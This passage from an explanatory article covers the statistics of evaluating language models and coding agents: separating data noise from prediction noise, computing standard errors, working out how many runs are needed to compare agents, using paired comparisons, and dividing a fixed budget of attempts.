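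Kazdan and colleagues also use each new attempt on the task that looks hardest so far. At k = 100, the model will almost certainly solve a task whether its success rate is 0.25 or 0.75, but its chance of solving the task is about 10% if the rate is 0.001 and about 87% if it is 0.02.

The beta distribution can still fail badly. Singh and Singh fitted it to the GSM8K results, and it predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, when the best estimate was about 0.2%. The discrepancy came from a single problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. Its success rate on every other problem was above 20%, and a smooth curve fitted to those easy problems assigns almost no probability to a very hard one. Such forecasts are useful when researchers have checked them against more attempts, but the original data alone cannot confirm them.

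### How precise one model's score is

A model's average score is uncertain because the researchers could have drawn different tasks (data noise) and the model could have answered the same tasks differently (prediction noise).

Suppose researchers draw N tasks at random from a large population and make n attempts at each. Let μ be the average success rate over the population. The observed share of successes on one task differs from μ partly because the task is easier or harder than average. Let D be the variance of success rates between tasks.

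The observed share also differs from the task's own success rate because of luck, which has variance p(1 − p) / n. Let W be the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks, so that luck adds W/n on average. Luck averages out to zero whatever the task's success rate is, so the two deviations are uncorrelated and their variances add up. Averaging over N tasks then divides the total by N, so the variance of the score is

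(D + W/n) / N

Extra attempts reduce only the second term, while extra tasks reduce both. D and W add to μ(1 − μ), so with one attempt per task the variance is μ(1 − μ) / N.

If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, D is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Standard error for all tasks of this kind | Standard error for these tasks only |
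|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 2.9 | 0 |
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

One attempt at each of 500 tasks gives a more precise estimate for tasks of this kind than unlimited attempts at 100 tasks.

The last column leaves out D, because the choice of tasks doesn't matter to someone who cares only about those particular tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are all published. Most benchmarks are supposed to measure a more general ability, so the third column is usually relevant.

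Researchers can calculate the standard error without knowing D or W. They find each task's share of successes, then divide the standard deviation of those shares by √N. For the four invented programs, whose shares are 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, this gives a standard error of 22 percentage points around the AVG-5 of 45%.

### Attempts are not extra tasks

Treating the 20 attempts at those four programs as 20 separate tasks would give a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 20), or 11 points, which is half the correct figure.

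Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the same mistake with a simulation of 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with success rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The average success rate was 48.25%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 2.5 points, just over a third of that. More attempts at the same 20 tasks would widen the gap, because the incorrect standard error would keep shrinking towards zero.

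*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar error with real models. The study tested 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode problems, with five attempts per problem and prompt. Pooling the attempts made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for estimating performance on new problems. For performance on the same 99 problems, the pooled intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because pooling treats differences in difficulty between problems as random variation.

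Repeating attempts was also less useful than in the example where success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. On average, a model's five attempts all succeeded or all failed on 80% of the problems, so there was little run-to-run variation to average out. Compared with a single attempt, unlimited attempts would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the typical model and by at most 23% for any model, versus 42% in the example.

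These figures depend on the settings. Most of the models ran at temperature 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably make their answers vary more. Problems of medium difficulty would also add random variation that has to be averaged out.

### Error bars for small benchmarks

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought this way of separating the two kinds of noise to language models. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), raises the possibility that a higher-scoring model might "simply have gotten lucky in the choice of questions". Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population, as in the derivation above. He also gives a correction for questions that come in related groups, such as several issues from the same software project. Ten such issues may provide less information than ten unrelated ones, so the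 ordinary standard error can be too small.

Researchers usually turn these standard errors into confidence intervals using the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but understates the uncertainty with fewer than a few hundred. For example, if a model solves 20 tasks out of 20 on one attempt each, the normal approximation gives an interval from 100% to 100%. If every average score is assumed to be equally likely beforehand, a Bayesian interval runs from 84% to almost 100%.

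Bayesian methods can also misestimate average success when there are several attempts per task. Suppose a model attempts each task five times and succeeds on 90% of attempts overall. If we estimate each task's success rate separately, with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the calculation in effect adds one success and one failure to every task. The average then falls from 4.5 successes out of 5 to 5.5 out of 7, or 79%. This doesn't change the ranking of models with the same number of attempts, but 79% is a poor estimate of the model's success rate. A prior fitted to the whole benchmark, like the beta distribution that Kazdan and colleagues use, largely avoids the problem.

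An interval based only on the success rates of the tasks tested also leaves out data noise. With several hundred unrelated tasks, Miller's approach is simpler and should be accurate enough. Bayesian intervals are more useful with only a few dozen tasks or when scores are close to 0% or 100%.

### How many runs it takes to compare two agents

Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature, running each ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with the same agent software and settings.

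The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so two runs of the same agent will differ by two points or more about a third of the time. An improvement from 31% to 33%, measured with one run of each agent, is very little evidence that the second agent is better.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs would be enough. Suppose each agent has n runs, and the standard deviation between runs is σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). By the usual 5% standard, researchers count a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference, Δ, must exceed it by another 0.84 standard errors. This means that

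n ≥ 2 × (2.80 × σ / Δ)²

With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a difference of two points takes 2 × (2.80 × 0.75)², or 8.8, which rounds up to nine runs of each agent. Halving the difference quadruples the number:

| True difference | Runs of each agent if σ = 0.7 | If σ = 1.5 | If σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The three values of σ are the smallest, the median and the largest among the 12 combinations. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, typically within about a quarter of the true value, so some of the difference between 0.7 and 1.8 may be due to chance.

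Wang describes a better way to estimate σ, which is to calculate W from the results on each task and take √(W/N). In a simulation with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, the variance calculated from the five overall scores had about 500 times the sampling variance of the task-by-task estimate. The task-by-task method assumes that luck on one task is independent of luck on another, so it would miss the effect of a busy server that lowered the score for a whole run.

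The table of required runs applies only to the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Thirty-six runs can show that one agent is a point better on those tasks, but the other agent might score higher on a different 500 issues. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with one kind of agent software, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. These two numbers imply that W, the average variance between runs on the same task, and D, the variance in success rates between tasks, are both about 0.11. Even after unlimited runs on these tasks, its average score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points as an estimate of its success rate on similar issues.

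The same calculation applies when a team has only one task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and measured how well each program ranked delayed flights above punctual ones. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation of scores within a pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores.

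If the researchers had compared pairings with only three attempts each, the weaker one would have come out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 attempts with each. Three attempts were too few to show which agent was better, but keeping the best of three programs that followed the rules did reliably give a better program than a single attempt.

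### Why pairing makes extra attempts more valuable

When two models attempt the same tasks, researchers can compare them by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task. This is called a paired comparison. A hard task usually lowers both scores, so the subtraction removes much of the effect of difficulty.

The models' luck does not cancel in this way, because one model's attempts are independent of the other's. If D_diff is the variance between tasks of the difference in success rates, the variance of the difference in scores is

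(D_diff + W_A/n + W_B/n) / N

D_diff is small when the same tasks are hard for both models. Most of the remaining noise then comes from chance variation between attempts, and extra attempts can reduce it.

To see how large the effect is, suppose again that there are 100 tasks and that each model's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two models. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

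| Attempts at each task | One model's score | Difference, different tasks for each model | Difference, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

Unlimited attempts reduce the standard error of a single score by 42% and that of the paired difference by 78%. Pairing and repetition each help only modestly on their own, but using both gives a large gain.

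Wang found this pattern across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually greater than data noise. Two models scoring near 50% on the 164 problems of HumanEval would need to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, if the comparison is unpaired and each model attempts each problem once. Either pairing the results or averaging many attempts reduces this to about eight points, and doing both reduces it to between two and four.

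Averaging can help even more when comparing two versions of the same model. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training methods that started from the same model. Data noise was only about a sixth of prediction noise. In a paired comparison with one attempt per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging the results of five successive versions from each method raised it to 3.5.

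This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that repetition achieves little. Their estimate applies to single scores, where differences in task difficulty remain, while Wang's finding is about differences between models. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, Wang also found that prediction noise dominated paired comparisons at temperature 0.8, while data noise dominated at 0.2.

Wang's rule of thumb for published scores based on one attempt per task is that the standard error of the paired difference between two models is usually close to that of one model's score, √(μ(1 − μ) / N), where μ is the score and N is the number of tasks. On 500 tasks with scores near 50%, this is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points could easily be chance.

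With enough attempts, even a trivial difference will pass a statistical test. Wang gives the example of one model that answers every true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. Many attempts would show that the second is better, but a user who took a majority vote over many answers would get almost every question right with either model. Researchers also need to decide how large a difference would matter.

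### Can a smaller benchmark give the same answer?

Another way to save money is to test agents on fewer tasks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) examines how much of a benchmark researchers need to reach the same conclusions about which agent is better as they would with all the tasks. 15% of the tasks were enough for AppWorld and 25% for τ-bench, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% left more than a quarter of the comparisons undecided.

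For SWE-bench Lite, the number of tasks needed changed when the goal was to tell whether one agent led another by at least a certain margin. With a margin of ten points, 35% of the tasks were enough. These figures measure when a smaller test agrees with the full benchmark, but the full benchmark's results may not hold for tasks outside it.

### Dividing a fixed budget

If researchers have plenty of suitable tasks, one attempt at each of many tasks gives the most precise average for a given number of attempts. But a single attempt at each task doesn't show how much the answers vary from run to run. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) recommend a compromise of trying every task once and then repeating a random selection of them.

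The test used recorded results from 16 model configurations on the 880 programming tasks of LiveCodeBench. Each configuration had five recorded attempts per task, and the aim was to estimate its average over all 4,400 results from only 1,100 of them. The proposed method used one attempt at every task and a second attempt at 220 randomly chosen tasks. The alternative, drawing 1,100 results completely at random, would miss about 210 of the tasks.

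Cheng and colleagues' method gave narrower confidence intervals for 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. The intervals are narrow when repeated attempts mostly give the same result, because that suggests the unseen attempts would too. When 15 tasks were repeated instead of 220, the intervals were narrower for only nine configurations.

The method did much worse in experiments where one planned run could include several attempts by an agent. Its intervals were narrower than those from random selection in only six of 144 comparisons. The intervals apply only to the recorded attempts at those 880 tasks, so they leave out data noise.

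The same division of attempts still works well as the first stage of a larger plan. Suppose a team has 880 tasks and can run 1,100 attempts with each of two models. It tries every task once with each model, then repeats 220 tasks that it chose at random before seeing any results.

Two attempts at a task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so we can estimate W as half the share of repeated tasks on which the two attempts disagree. If a model's results differ on 44 of the 220 repeated tasks, W is about 0.10. If that model's average score is 60%, D is 0.60 × 0.40 − 0.10, or 0.14. The standard error is then about 1.0 point when the score is used to estimate the model's average success on those 880 tasks, and 1.6 points when it is used to estimate average success on all tasks of the same kind.

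Next, the team compares the models task by task. Suppose W is 0.10 for both, and the differences between their first attempts have a variance of 0.22. Subtracting the 0.20 that comes from luck leaves a D_diff of 0.02. This estimate is rough, and the true value could easily be close to 0 or as high as 0.05. If it is 0.02, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, and the team has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.2 points.

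If a two-point difference would affect the team's choice, the team needs about eight attempts at every task with each model, or about 14,000 attempts in all. Its 880 tasks are too few to detect a one-point difference on tasks in general, which would take about 1,570 tasks even with unlimited attempts at each. If the team cares only about the tasks it has, 18 attempts at each would be enough to detect a one-point difference.

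When new tasks are expensive to write and check, Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of attempts at each:

n = √((W / D) × (cost of a new task / cost of an attempt))

To compare two models, we can replace D with D_diff, W with the sum of the two models' values of W, and the cost of an attempt with the cost of one attempt by each model. Suppose a new task costs as much as ten attempts, or ten attempts by each model in a comparison. With the team's figures, the best number of attempts per task is about three for measuring one model's score and about ten by each model for comparing the two.
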